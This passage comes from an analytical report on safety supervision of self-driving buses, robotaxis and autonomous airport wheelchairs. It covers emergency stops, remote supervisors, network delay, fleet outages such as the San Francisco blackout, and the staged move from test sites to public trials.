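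Until the operator pressed GO, the bus would brake for anyone on the crossing or on the pavement beside it. Pressing GO ordered the bus to move and also removed the pavement from that zone. The designers did this because a traffic guide or a bystander at the kerb could otherwise have kept the bus waiting indefinitely, but it switched off the protection that would have detected the athlete on the pavement. The side sensors remained active, but they triggered the brakes only within half a metre. He was walking at 1.2 m/s, so he covered that distance in about 0.4 seconds, while the bus took 1.3 seconds to stop.

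The operator's check was also out of date by the time the bus reached the crossing. He had pressed GO about five seconds earlier, and the athlete walked 6 metres in that time. The Japanese committee concluded that the athlete's intention was hard to predict when the operator pressed GO, but became predictable about four seconds before standstill, when the athlete turned towards the crossing. It estimated that the operator responded 0.8 to 1.2 seconds too late. If the operator had let the bus stop completely and watched for about five seconds, he might have seen the athlete turn.

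The bus operator had some reason to expect the athlete to wait. A traffic guide stood at the crossing with an arm out, as guides did to hold back pedestrians. The guide assumed that the athlete would stop and didn't call out. Guides holding back pedestrians had also repeatedly asked bus operators to go through promptly. Toyota and the organisers had agreed that pedestrians had priority, but the security company had taught its guides that the buses did. Toyota had asked for traffic lights and believed that the junction needed six guides, but there were two.

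The committee couldn't interview him, so it is unknown why he chose SLOW DOWN instead of the emergency stop. SLOW DOWN was designed to take effect slowly, changing the acceleration smoothly to protect passengers. The emergency stop was much more disruptive. It cut all power, the control room then told every other bus to halt at its next stop, and a specialist crew had to come out to reset the stopped bus. This could make operators hesitate, although they had pressed the button 42 times while the village was open for the Olympics, slightly more than once a day. The committee tried to simulate whether the emergency stop would have prevented the collision, but Toyota didn't supply the delay and braking data needed for a reliable answer. Cutting the power also erased the detailed sensor data from the accident, which the bus had not yet saved.

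Jiji Press' *選手村事故、書類送検 自動運転バス操作のトヨタ社員* (2022) reported that police attributed the collision to the operator's negligence and found no problem with the vehicle's functions or structure. The committee's account supports a broader explanation, that the bus worked as designed but the design relied on a single glance, several seconds before the danger, at a place where many people couldn't see the bus coming. When service resumed, Toyota gave operators manual control of acceleration, braking and stopping, and added crew members. The number of guides at junctions rose from six to more than 20.

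A hold-to-run button would make this kind of restart safer, because an operator who became unsure on the way to the crossing could stop the device by letting go. The restart button should also leave obstacle detection on wherever possible. If the button has to switch off part of the detection, the permission should expire after a second or two, so that the operator has to look again before the device reaches the crossing.

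### Slopes, crossings and escape routes

Some stopping places are dangerous even if the device is restarted correctly. On a slope, spring-applied brakes hold a powered wheelchair after a stop, but most chairs also have a lever that releases the brakes so that someone can push the chair. Anyone who pulls that lever on a ramp has to keep the chair and its rider from rolling, and together they can weigh well over 100 kg.

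Stopping on a road crossing can be worse than carrying on. Suppose a wheelchair one metre long is crossing at 1 m/s, and its supervisor becomes uneasy about a cyclist when the front of the chair is 3.5 metres from the far kerb. If the chair keeps moving, it will be completely off the road in 4.5 seconds. If the supervisor stops it and takes 30 seconds to reset it, the lights may change while the rider is still in the road. The supervisor should therefore check the whole crossing before the chair leaves the kerb, and once it is on the road, stop it only for a danger more immediate than the traffic. Trains and trams can't steer around a stranded chair, so level crossings and tram tracks need even more caution.

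A self-driving wheelchair that stops in a fire exit blocks everyone behind it, and its rider may be unable to get out and walk. The fire alarm could even trigger the stop, if the designers have programmed the device to halt whenever anything unusual happens. A stop command sent to many devices at once can block a whole corridor or street.

### Choosing between staying put and moving

The main remedies help with some of these dangers and make others worse.

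| Design choice | What it helps to prevent | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler braking | Falls and jolts on board | Collisions with people close ahead |
| Seat belts and chest straps | Falls, even when the device brakes hard | Delays in getting out of a stranded device |
| Permission to move to a safe spot | Harm to a device standing in traffic or blocking an exit | Injury to someone the sensors have missed |
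| A restart procedure | Setting off while the danger is still there | Long waits in a dangerous place |

The Las Vegas shuttle needed to move and the Cruise car needed to stay where it was, so a fixed rule to do either would have failed in one of the two cases. A better rule depends on why the device stopped. If it may have touched someone, or has lost track of a person who was close to it, it should stay locked until somebody has looked around and underneath it. After any other stop, it can move to a safe place once someone has checked that the way is clear.

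Checking underneath a wheelchair is easier than checking underneath a robotaxi, because a supervisor walking beside the chair can do it within seconds. But the supervisor also needs a way to move the chair, which a stop control doesn't provide. A hold-to-run button that drives it at a slow walking pace would be enough on most pavements, if the supervisor has practised resetting the emergency stop and using the button before the trial begins.

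## Supervising self-driving wheelchairs

The rider of a self-driving wheelchair is more exposed to its mistakes than anyone else. Their feet usually reach an obstacle first, and every hard stop throws their weight forward. The rider is also often the only person close enough to stop the chair, but many people who need a wheelchair can't press a button quickly, and some can't press one at all.

Changi Airport avoids this problem by accepting only riders who can walk short distances. Most of the evidence about people with more severe disabilities comes from clinical trials, which were much smaller and mostly tested chairs that the rider still steered. Neither the airport nor the clinical trials cover the hardest case, a person who can barely move and rides alone in a self-driving chair.

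### What the rider, an attendant and a control room can do

The table compares possible supervisors of a chair that travels at 3.5 km/h, the speed at Changi, and brakes at 1 m/s² in an emergency. The delays are assumptions and run from when the danger becomes visible until the brakes start to work. For the control room, they include half a second for the video and the stop command to cross the network.

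| Supervisor | What they can see or feel | What they may miss | Delay | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider with a hand on the button | The way ahead, and their own pain or faintness | Low objects near the footrests, people coming from behind | 1.2 s | 1.6 m |
| Rider who has to reach for the button | The same | The same | 3 s | 3.4 m |
| Attendant beside the chair with a radio stop | The rider, the chair and the people around it | Discomfort that the rider doesn't show | 1.2 s | 1.6 m |
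| Control-room supervisor already watching this chair | Whatever the cameras and map show | Anything outside the cameras' view | 1.7 s | 2.1 m |

An attendant is this fast only when holding a transmitter or within reach of the chair. One who has to run from 10 metres behind at 3 m/s needs about five seconds to catch the chair, which travels nearly 5 metres in that time. The control-room figure holds only if the supervisor is looking at the right chair, which becomes less likely with every chair added.

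The rider who has to reach for the button is worse off than the table suggests. With normal braking of 0.4 m/s² and a margin of half a metre, the chair starts braking 1.7 metres from an obstacle. This rider needs 3.4 metres, so they would have to press the button when the chair is still twice as far away and behaving normally. For them to wait to see whether it brakes, the chair would have to stop 2.2 metres short of every obstacle, which would make it useless in a busy terminal.

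A rider with slow or weak arms is therefore a poor safeguard against obstacles that the chair has missed. Their stop button is still valuable for problems that only they can feel, such as faintness, pain or sliding forward in the seat. Many of these develop slowly enough that a three-second reach is acceptable. An organiser who counts the rider as a supervisor in the safety case should treat stopping for obstacles and stopping for these problems as separate jobs, because a rider may be able to do only one of them.

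Some riders need an alternative to a hand button, such as a switch in the headrest or a tube that responds to breath. A hold-to-run control, which stops the chair when released, needs care because a weak hand tires and lets go, while a hand in spasm may keep gripping when the rider wants to stop. Before each ride, staff could test how quickly the rider can stop the chair as it creeps forward, which would take less than a minute. Anyone who is too slow could still travel with an attendant who holds a stop control.

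Voice control suits people who can't use their hands, but it is a poor way to stop a wheelchair in an emergency. *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* (Boucher, Atrash and colleagues, 2013) describes a wheelchair built in Montreal that took spoken commands. Each rider first read sentences aloud so that the speech recognition software could adapt to their voice. A second program then estimated what the rider meant and asked a question if that estimate was uncertain. Asking makes sense when the command is to park beside a table, but if the rider shouts "stop" at 1 m/s, the wheelchair travels another 2 metres during two seconds of clarification.

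Riders may also hesitate to stop for reasons unrelated to their bodies, such as being late for a flight and not wanting to wait for staff. Changi reduces this pressure by offering its chairs mainly to people with more than an hour and a half between flights, according to The Straits Times.

### The trials at Changi Airport

Changi Airport Group started the passenger trials in Terminal 3 in March 2025 and later extended them to Terminal 2. Before carrying passengers, it tested the chairs' speed controls, obstacle detection, navigation, and passenger safety and comfort. It then invited selected travellers who had asked for wheelchair assistance. The group's announcement, reprinted by Global Travel Media (2026), describes trained staff as "available throughout the journey" during the trials. It doesn't specify whether staff walked beside every chair or could only be reached by phone, or whether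 they carried a stop control.

According to WHILL (2026), the Japanese company that makes the chairs, passengers using the current service can ask for help but don't need a continuous one-to-one escort. Staff may therefore have supervised the trials more closely than the service that followed. If they quietly corrected the chairs' mistakes during the trials, the rider or the control room will now have to deal with those mistakes.

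The service will also be much busier. According to WHILL, the trials used ten chairs. They carried 13,000 passengers over about 16 months, or roughly 27 a day, which is fewer than three per chair if all ten ran throughout. The airport receives about 2,300 requests for mobility assistance a day, and according to its announcement, the chairs' share is about 10%. That would be 230 rides a day, or 13 for each of the 18 chairs in the first phase. At that rate, the service would carry 13,000 passengers in about eight weeks.

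The airport's announcement does not include the number of collisions, injuries or staff interventions. The case for removing the escort would be quite strong if staff had never intervened, but 100 interventions in 13,000 rides would mean that the new service would probably have nearly two situations a day that call for one.

Even 13,000 rides without an injury would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of one injury in about 4,300 rides, or one every 19 days at 230 rides a day. All the passengers in the trials could walk a little, so the result wouldn't apply to people who can't walk at all.

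Several publications covered the trials, but their figures come from the same source. Global Travel Media reprinted the announcement, Passenger Terminal Today summarised it, and The Straits Times reported from a demonstration that the airport held for journalists. These reports show what the airport and SATS claim, but they add no independent evidence about safety.

### Two safety features and the empty chair

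The chairs at Changi move only with the seat belt fastened, but a fastened belt can still be too loose to hold the rider. If this interlock also works during the ride, unbuckling stops the chair just when nothing is holding the rider in. For someone with poor trunk control, the chair should then slow down very gradually and call for help.

The rider's stop button is also limited because the chair often has no rider. Staff at Changi send chairs to arrival gates remotely, according to WHILL, and chairs at other airports drive themselves back after a ride. On these trips, there is no rider, who would have the best view and be closest to the button. Even an empty chair is heavy enough to injure someone it runs into, such as a toddler. A passer-by might press the button if it is large, visible and clearly labelled.

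For an empty trip, either somebody has to fasten the belt across the seat or the interlock has to let the chair drive with the belt unfastened. The second option would require the chair to reliably detect whether someone is sitting in it, since a fault could let it drive off with an unbelted passenger.

### Heathrow, Detroit and Zurich

Three other airports have announced trials with somewhat different arrangements. At Heathrow's Terminal 3, passengers choose a destination on a touchscreen and the chair takes them there, then returns to its base by itself. WHILL (2026) announced that trial in June. The announcement describes all-round sensors and automatic stopping, but does not mention a stop button for the rider or anyone watching the chairs.

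At Detroit Metropolitan Airport, staff are more closely involved at the start. AviationPros reports that they escort passengers to a loading area after security and show them how to use the chair. The chairs have an emergency stop, adjustable speed and remote monitoring, and a virtual boundary keeps them inside the permitted area. Passengers can go to toilets and shops as well as their gates, so they may get in and out of the chair several times, often with no staff nearby.

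Zurich Airport plans a three-year trial of four self-driving wheelchairs on fixed routes. According to Blick's *Des fauteuils roulants autonomes débarquent à Zurich*, staff explain the chair to each passenger before the ride, and the passenger can press an SOS button to ask for help. Unless the button also stops the chair, a frightened passenger will keep moving while waiting for an answer. The trial should be long enough to show how often passengers use the button, if the airport publishes the figures.

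WHILL claims more than a million self-driving rides at 26 airports and other sites. With that many rides, even fairly rare injuries should have occurred often enough to count. The figure would therefore be strong evidence about safety if WHILL also published the injuries and separated rides with an escort from rides without one. None of these announcements mentions a collision or injury, but that doesn't show that there were none, because a company has little reason to mention a minor injury when it launches a service.

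### What the clinical trials measured

Researchers have tested "intelligent wheelchairs" in hospitals, schools and care homes for decades. In most of these chairs, the rider steers with a joystick and the chair only helps, for instance by stopping before it hits a wall. The joystick springs back to the middle when released, so the rider can stop by letting go, whereas a passenger at Changi Airport has to press a button. Good results from the clinical trials therefore don't apply directly to airport chairs.

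*Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes tests in Toronto of a device that sits between a wheelchair's joystick and its motors. A camera measures the distance to objects ahead. If an object is too close, the device blocks movement straight ahead, to the forward left or to the forward right, depending on where the object is. After the wheelchair has been still for about two seconds, a recorded voice suggests a way out, such as "try turning left". The block lifts as soon as the camera detects free space, so a rider who is still pushing the joystick would presumably start moving again at once.

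The device reacted correctly in all the staged situations, which included a wall, a walking frame, a cane and a moving person. How and colleagues then asked older adults with cognitive impairments to drive an obstacle course with and without the device. The two people who completed the trial had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding with the device, but they didn't finish the course any faster. This shows that the device can help somebody, but a trial with two people is far too small to show how often it would fail in a care home.

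How and colleagues also summarise an earlier trial of a wheelchair from the University of Zaragoza. Four pupils with cerebral palsy, aged 11 to 16, practised for up to an hour on a computer simulation. A week later they drove the chair around their school, using a screen that offered them obstacle-free directions. They mostly reached their destinations, but six collisions required outside help. Some happened because the obstacle was lower than the chair's laser, which scans a single horizontal plane. Such a chair could fail to detect a child sitting on the floor for the same reason.

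Those six interventions came after the chair had hit something, so they don't measure how well anyone was supervising. They do show why a rider alone may not be enough. A pupil who can choose a direction on a screen may still be unable to free a chair stuck against a bench, or even to see what it has hit.

Boucher and colleagues tested the Montreal wheelchair more thoroughly. Seventeen people, nine of them regular users of powered wheelchairs, did a set of everyday tasks such as passing through doorways and parking. The 32 sessions took 25 hours and covered 9 kilometres. The regular users' safety scores were 3% lower and their performance scores 4% lower with the self-driving functions than with ordinary driving, but neither difference was statistically significant.

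Boucher and colleagues conclude that proficient users can do as well with the new controls as with the old ones. This is plausible because these users had more than six years of experience with ordinary driving and about half an hour with the new mode. But the test had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real loss of safety. The claim that the chair reduced collisions by more than 60% is also weak, because it is based on a comparison with other groups' wheelchairs, not with the same riders driving normally.

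*SWADAPT1* (2021), a French pilot study by Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, tested an anti-collision system on 23 people with neurological conditions who already drove powered wheelchairs. On the hardest of three circuits, 61% of them hit something without the system and 39% with it.

The airport trials were much larger than these studies. If the average ride at Changi was only 300 metres, the trials there covered about 3,900 kilometres, more than 400 times the 9 kilometres the Montreal chair travelled. The Montreal team published safety scores, but the airport's announcement includes none.

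A table by How and colleagues summarizes the design and results of seven earlier clinical trials. It gives collisions, driving times and preferences, but not who could stop each chair or how often they did. It mentions a stop button for the rider in only one trial, which tested a Spanish chair called PALMA for children aged three to seven. A therapist presumably stood close by in most of these trials. Without a record of what the therapist did, it is unclear whether a session was safe partly because of the therapist.

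Longer trials showed whether people learned to drive the chairs and whether the chairs suited them, which a single session can't. In a British school project, four children with cerebral palsy had two one-hour sessions a week for eight weeks, starting in one room and later moving into the rest of the school. Three of them learned at least three driving skills, and their trainers gradually reduced the chair's help. In a Canadian nursing home, six people with mild dementia tried a chair with a skirt of contact sensors. After 12 hours of training, one gained mobility and well-being, while another disliked the chair's slow speed and bulky look. The others weren't suited to using it for longer.

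### Agreeing to the ride

Airport passengers mostly consent by choosing between services. In Zurich, the chairs are voluntary and passengers can keep a personal escort, while passengers in Detroit can choose an ordinary wheelchair. At Changi, SATS staff select suitable passengers in advance using information from the airline. That information may show that somebody can walk to the toilet but not whether they can press a button or understand a spoken warning, which is another reason to check these abilities at the chair.

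Passengers have a real choice only if someone can come to push them in time. A passenger who would have to wait 40 minutes, with a flight leaving in an hour, will take the self-driving chair whatever they think of it. Passengers also need to know what the person in the control room can do. A rider who believes that someone is watching constantly and can stop the chair will pay less attention, which is a mistake if the control room only tracks the chair's position.

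Consent is harder to obtain from someone with dementia because they may be unable to weigh the risks of a prototype. In many countries a relative or guardian decides for them, but a relative who signed a form last month can't know how the rider feels today. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires researchers to consult someone close to the person. It also bars them from doing anything the person appears to object to, unless it is meant to protect the person from harm or to relieve pain or discomfort.

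Stopping the chair protects the rider, so an attendant can do it without asking. If the rider is crying or trying to climb out, the attendant should end the session rather than restart the chair. Staff in a control room would have trouble noticing such signs, especially in a rider who doesn't speak. Someone who can't give or withdraw consent in words therefore needs an attendant beside them, even if the chair drives perfectly.

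### When the rider wants to go on

Anyone with a stop control should be able to halt the chair at once, because there is no time to argue before a collision. Once the chair has stopped, the rider may want to continue. The rider can't insist on this if the attendant stopped the chair to protect other people, because those people never agreed to take part in a trial.

The rider has a stronger claim to decide when the chair stops if nobody else is in danger. People who drive ordinary powered wheelchairs take risks with kerbs and traffic every day without asking permission. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits states to facilitating personal mobility "in the manner and at the time of their choice". The convention binds governments, not wheelchair makers, but letting strangers halt a chair whenever they feel uneasy fits badly with that aim.

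The risk in a trial comes from software that the rider can't inspect, and the attendant may have noticed a fault that the rider doesn't know about. That justifies stopping the self-driving mode and explaining why, but not keeping the rider there. A Changi passenger can unbuckle and walk away, but for someone who can't walk, a stop that only other people can reset is a form of confinement. Such a rider should be able to continue at low speed with a joystick or have someone push them straight away.

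The clinical trials suggest that how much control people want depends partly on how well they can drive. How and colleagues report that disabled riders of one early chair, Hephaestus, preferred driving with its help, although it made them slower and didn't prevent every collision. In a trial of another chair, CARMEN, 18 mostly older adults drove through a household course. Some couldn't finish when the chair only prevented collisions, but all finished when it shared the steering. But those with high cognitive ability may have resisted the help. A chair with adjustable assistance would suit both groups better than one that always takes over.

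How and colleagues believe the technology should support drivers instead of replacing them, and their device overrides the rider's steering only when a collision is close. Many care homes ban powered wheelchairs for people with cognitive impairments, who make up about 65% of older adults in Canadian institutions. A resident who would otherwise have no powered wheelchair gains control over their movements from one that sometimes stops them from going forward. The same override would take control away from an experienced driver who can already go anywhere, so that driver should be able to switch it off, at least where nobody else is at risk.

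## Remote supervision of several devices at once

An attendant beside every wheelchair costs about as much as someone to push it. To save labour, an operator therefore has to move supervisors to a control room and assign each one several devices. The protection they provide depends on whether they are already watching a device when something goes wrong or find out only when it sends a help request.

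### Watching, driving and helping

A person in a control room can drive a device remotely, assist it on request, or watch its video continuously and stop it if necessary.

In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) classify remote driving and remote emergency stops as "remote control", a safety-critical role that requires continual oversight. They write that remote assistance should be neither safety-critical nor urgent, and so demands less of the network.

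Like the operator of Changi's baggage tractors, a remote assistant gets no alert about a person the device has failed to detect, but someone already watching or steering can see that person on the video. The UK government's 2023 code also requires remote operators to monitor constantly and have a full view of the road ahead, so they can't rely only on requests from the device.

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, requires them to stay safe even if nobody answers a request. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, replied that requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance". Tesla allows remote driving, but only to recover a stuck car after other measures have failed. The operator can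 take over when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can drive it at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h).

Remote assistance can also introduce a danger if a car acts on wrong advice. NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies said that their software would reject unsafe advice. Software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it may be unable to recognise a wrong answer when it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene.

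### What a screen leaves out

Someone standing in a corridor notices movement across roughly 180 degrees without turning their head. Cameras can cover a full circle, but a remote supervisor has to shrink the picture to fit the screen or choose which part to look at. A toddler approaching from the side may be only a few pixels high, or may appear in a camera view that isn't open on the screen.

Remote supervisors also lose sound and the feel of motion, which Kalaiyarasan and colleagues include under "embodiment". An attendant may hear a parent shout or a footrest scrape along a wall, and a safety driver feels a wheel go over something. Microphones can restore some of the sound. Zoox's remote staff can hear what the car's microphones pick up, but Motional's have no access to sound or cameras inside the cabin. Staff supervising a wheelchair under Motional's arrangement wouldn't notice the rider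 crying out in pain.

Moving video can make remote staff feel sick because they see motion that their inner ears don't detect. This matters more for someone watching or driving for a whole shift than for an assistant who looks at a stationary car for a few seconds.

### Network delay

For a remote stop, video has to travel over the network to the supervisor and the command has to travel back. Motional told Markey's staff that the trip from car to assistant takes 300 milliseconds and the return takes 80, for a total of 380 milliseconds. Waymo's median delay each way is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A round trip abroad therefore takes about half a second, the same delay assumed earlier for a wheelchair's control room.

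Even Motional's delay would use up the 0.35 seconds that the supervisor in the earlier wheelchair example had to spare. An average also doesn't show how long the worst delays are. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttle services, reported delays that were generally 100 to 140 milliseconds but reached 500 at worst. With a delay of 500 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres, not counting the distance it covered while the supervisor reacted.

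Delay harms steering more than stopping. It postpones a stop once, but it affects every steering correction because the remote driver is reacting to an old picture. Drivers therefore tend to steer too far and then have to steer back. MacKenzie and Ware measured a simple version of this effect in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993). When they delayed a computer pointer by 225 milliseconds, volunteers took 64% longer to reach targets on the screen than with almost no delay, and made about three times as many errors.

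Driving a vehicle remotely differs from moving a pointer, and a remote driver can compensate for delay by slowing down. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research has identified a comparable limit for remote assistance. Such a limit would depend heavily on what the assistant is asked to decide, since half a second hardly matters when the robot is stationary and the assistant is judging whether a path is closed.

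### How many devices one person can handle

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number of robots that one person can handle the "fan-out". A common estimate is

$$\text{fan-out} \approx \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

The estimated number of robots one person can supervise is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working again. The added one is the robot the person is helping while the others run. If each device can run for an hour and then needs two minutes of help, the estimate is 31 devices.

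This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the devices need help one after another, with no two overlapping. Real requests come at irregular times, so some arrive while the supervisor is busy. If $n$ devices each send $r$ requests an hour and a request takes $s$ hours on average, the supervisor is busy for a share $\rho = nrs$ of the time, and the mean wait is

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

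With 5 devices, about one request in six arrives while the supervisor is busy, and the mean wait is 24 seconds, including requests answered at once. With 15 devices, about half of requests arrive while the supervisor is busy, and the mean wait on the same basis is 2 minutes. Requests that are not answered at once wait an average of 2.4 minutes with 5 devices and 4 minutes with 15.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that help times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would halve. The formula also assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many devices are waiting. This approximation suits a large fleet, but in a small one the rate falls because a waiting device can't send another request. With this correction, the chance of finding the supervisor busy is 13% with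 5 devices and 44% with 15, and the mean wait is 17 seconds and 87 seconds respectively. For a fleet of 31, the supposed maximum, the same calculation gives a mean wait of about eight minutes, with four devices standing still at any moment.

Companies can shorten the waits by pooling their staff. If three supervisors share 15 devices, only 1.5% of requests come when all three are busy, and the mean wait is less than one second, compared with 24 seconds when each supervises five devices separately. But a supervisor may never have seen the device or the place before, and has to work out what is happening before answering.

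All of these waits are too long to prevent a collision. A wheelchair moving at 1 m/s travels 24 metres in 24 seconds, and if it has failed to detect a child, it doesn't send the supervisor a request for help.

If the supervisor instead watches all the devices continuously, looking at five screens in turn for two seconds each, each device goes unwatched for eight seconds at a time. When a danger appears, the supervisor is looking at the right screen only about one time in five, unless movement on another screen catches their eye.

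The fan-out formula gives the same result. A chair among pedestrians can safely go unwatched for about a second, because it may fail to detect someone only a metre or two away. If each look takes two seconds, the fan-out is 1.5, enough for one chair but not for two. One person supervising several moving devices therefore can't be the safeguard against collisions. Either the devices must be safe enough without that person, or each needs its own supervisor.

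### When every device needs help at once

The waiting times also assume that the devices get stuck for unrelated reasons. If a power cut makes all 15 request help at once and each request takes two minutes, a single supervisor reaches the last device after 28 minutes. Pooling doesn't help here, because three supervisors need ten minutes to clear the requests whether they share all the devices or look after five each.

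On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and conceded that they needed to change to suit the service's current size.

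*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the fleet for the whole Bay Area at just over 800, so SFCTA's count probably includes many cars more than once.

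According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

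The safety engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The evidence fits his view, because each car's request was reasonable by itself and the trouble came from the number of requests. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Writing for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

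Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting anyone. This removes the bottleneck, but also a second opinion when junctions are unusually confusing. Judging by the 7,000 crossings, the software usually handles dark junctions well. The value of the second opinion depends on how often an assistant's answer changed what a car did, which Waymo declined to tell Markey.

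More assistants might have prevented much of the trouble in San Francisco, but they are less useful when the system itself fails. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026) and reported no injuries, but Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and passengers getting out in traffic. One man said he spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road with lorries passing on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video, in which calls from the car's screen repeatedly cut off.

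A network failure can also stop a whole fleet. The San Francisco power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Halting a device when it loses its radio signal makes the stop control safe for one device, but in a network failure it would halt every device in the area at once. Several companies partly avoid this problem by designing their vehicles to find a safe stopping place without a connection. A wheelchair could similarly move to the side of a corridor, provided its obstacle detection is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

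The most dependable response to a surge is to run fewer devices. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026 after floods left several cars stuck, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). But a pause doesn't free the devices that have already stopped, so an airport with 15 self-driving wheelchairs needs enough staff in the terminal to reach 15 stranded riders, some of whom can't leave on foot.

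### How companies staff their remote centres

The table combines the companies' replies to Markey with figures that they later gave his staff. All the delays are one-way.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Working hours | Network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise the lorry | 12-hour shifts | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 7 h 45 min, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
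| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, or direct the car to stop | Not given | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, reposition the car, or drive it slowly as a last resort | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, never yet used outside training | Shifts of about 9 hours | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
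| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Regular breaks, hours not given | 333 ms at worst |

Mackworth's finding that attention drops within half an hour applies only partly to Aurora's 12-hour shifts, because Aurora's staff answer requests instead of watching for rare dangers. A 12-hour shift would be much harder to justify for someone who had to watch video from a wheelchair and stop the wheelchair in time.

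Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. On average, that is one assistant for every 43 cars, which together drive about 340 miles each hour. If every car sent one request an hour, assistants would have to answer each one in less than 84 seconds on average to keep up. Waymo says most exchanges last only seconds and the software usually resolves its own question before anyone answers.

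Waymo's assistants work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one centre fails, its work moves to another. About half are in the Philippines and need a driving licence recognised there, not an American one. A team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. Markey's office criticises the overseas staffing partly because it increases the communication delay. The extra tenth of a second would matter for remote driving, but it is a weak objection to responding to requests from a car that can wait. Knowledge of the road rules where the cars operate is a more serious concern, although Waymo says it teaches assistants those rules.

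The average of 43 cars doesn't show how many share an assistant at the busiest hour, or who is available when one city has an emergency. Waymo declined to give its ratio of assistants to cars at the San Francisco hearing, and treated it as confidential in its letter to Markey. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can estimate the neglect time or check whether there are enough staff. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but those percentages don't show how many interactions there were.

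These missing figures matter more as fleets grow. Tesla had 42 self-driving vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November (Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026)). If all of them were in service, the same number of remote staff could keep up only if each car needed help about one thirty-sixth as often. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)).

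Markey's inquiry covered cars, shuttles and lorries, so it provides no staffing figures for pavement robots. Their makers have used both remote driving and remote assistance. Coco, a company in Los Angeles, started with people steering its robots over the internet, which requires one person per moving robot. Starship's robots mostly drive themselves, with a person available to help when they get stuck.

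Kalaiyarasan and colleagues put remote assistance for last-mile deliveries on pavements in their lowest risk category, and rerouting a car on a public road one category higher. The lower rating is reasonable for a light robot that can stop and wait almost anywhere on a wide pavement. It is harder to justify for a heavy wheelchair in a crowd, because the rider can be hurt too and a long wait for help may be harmful.

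## How trials move from test sites to public places

A company that wants one person to supervise dozens of devices usually starts with at least one person per device and reduces supervision in steps. Each step exposes more people to the devices' mistakes or leaves fewer supervisors to correct them.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Errors in rare or dangerous situations, which engineers can repeat thousands of times | Whether real people and sensors behave like the simulated ones |
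| 2. Closed site | Faults in the brakes, sensors and stop control | How members of the public behave |
| 3. Staff as riders | Jolts, discomfort and confusing controls | How frail or uninformed riders manage |
| 4. Public place, one supervisor per device | Situations that nobody thought of staging | What would have happened without the supervisor |
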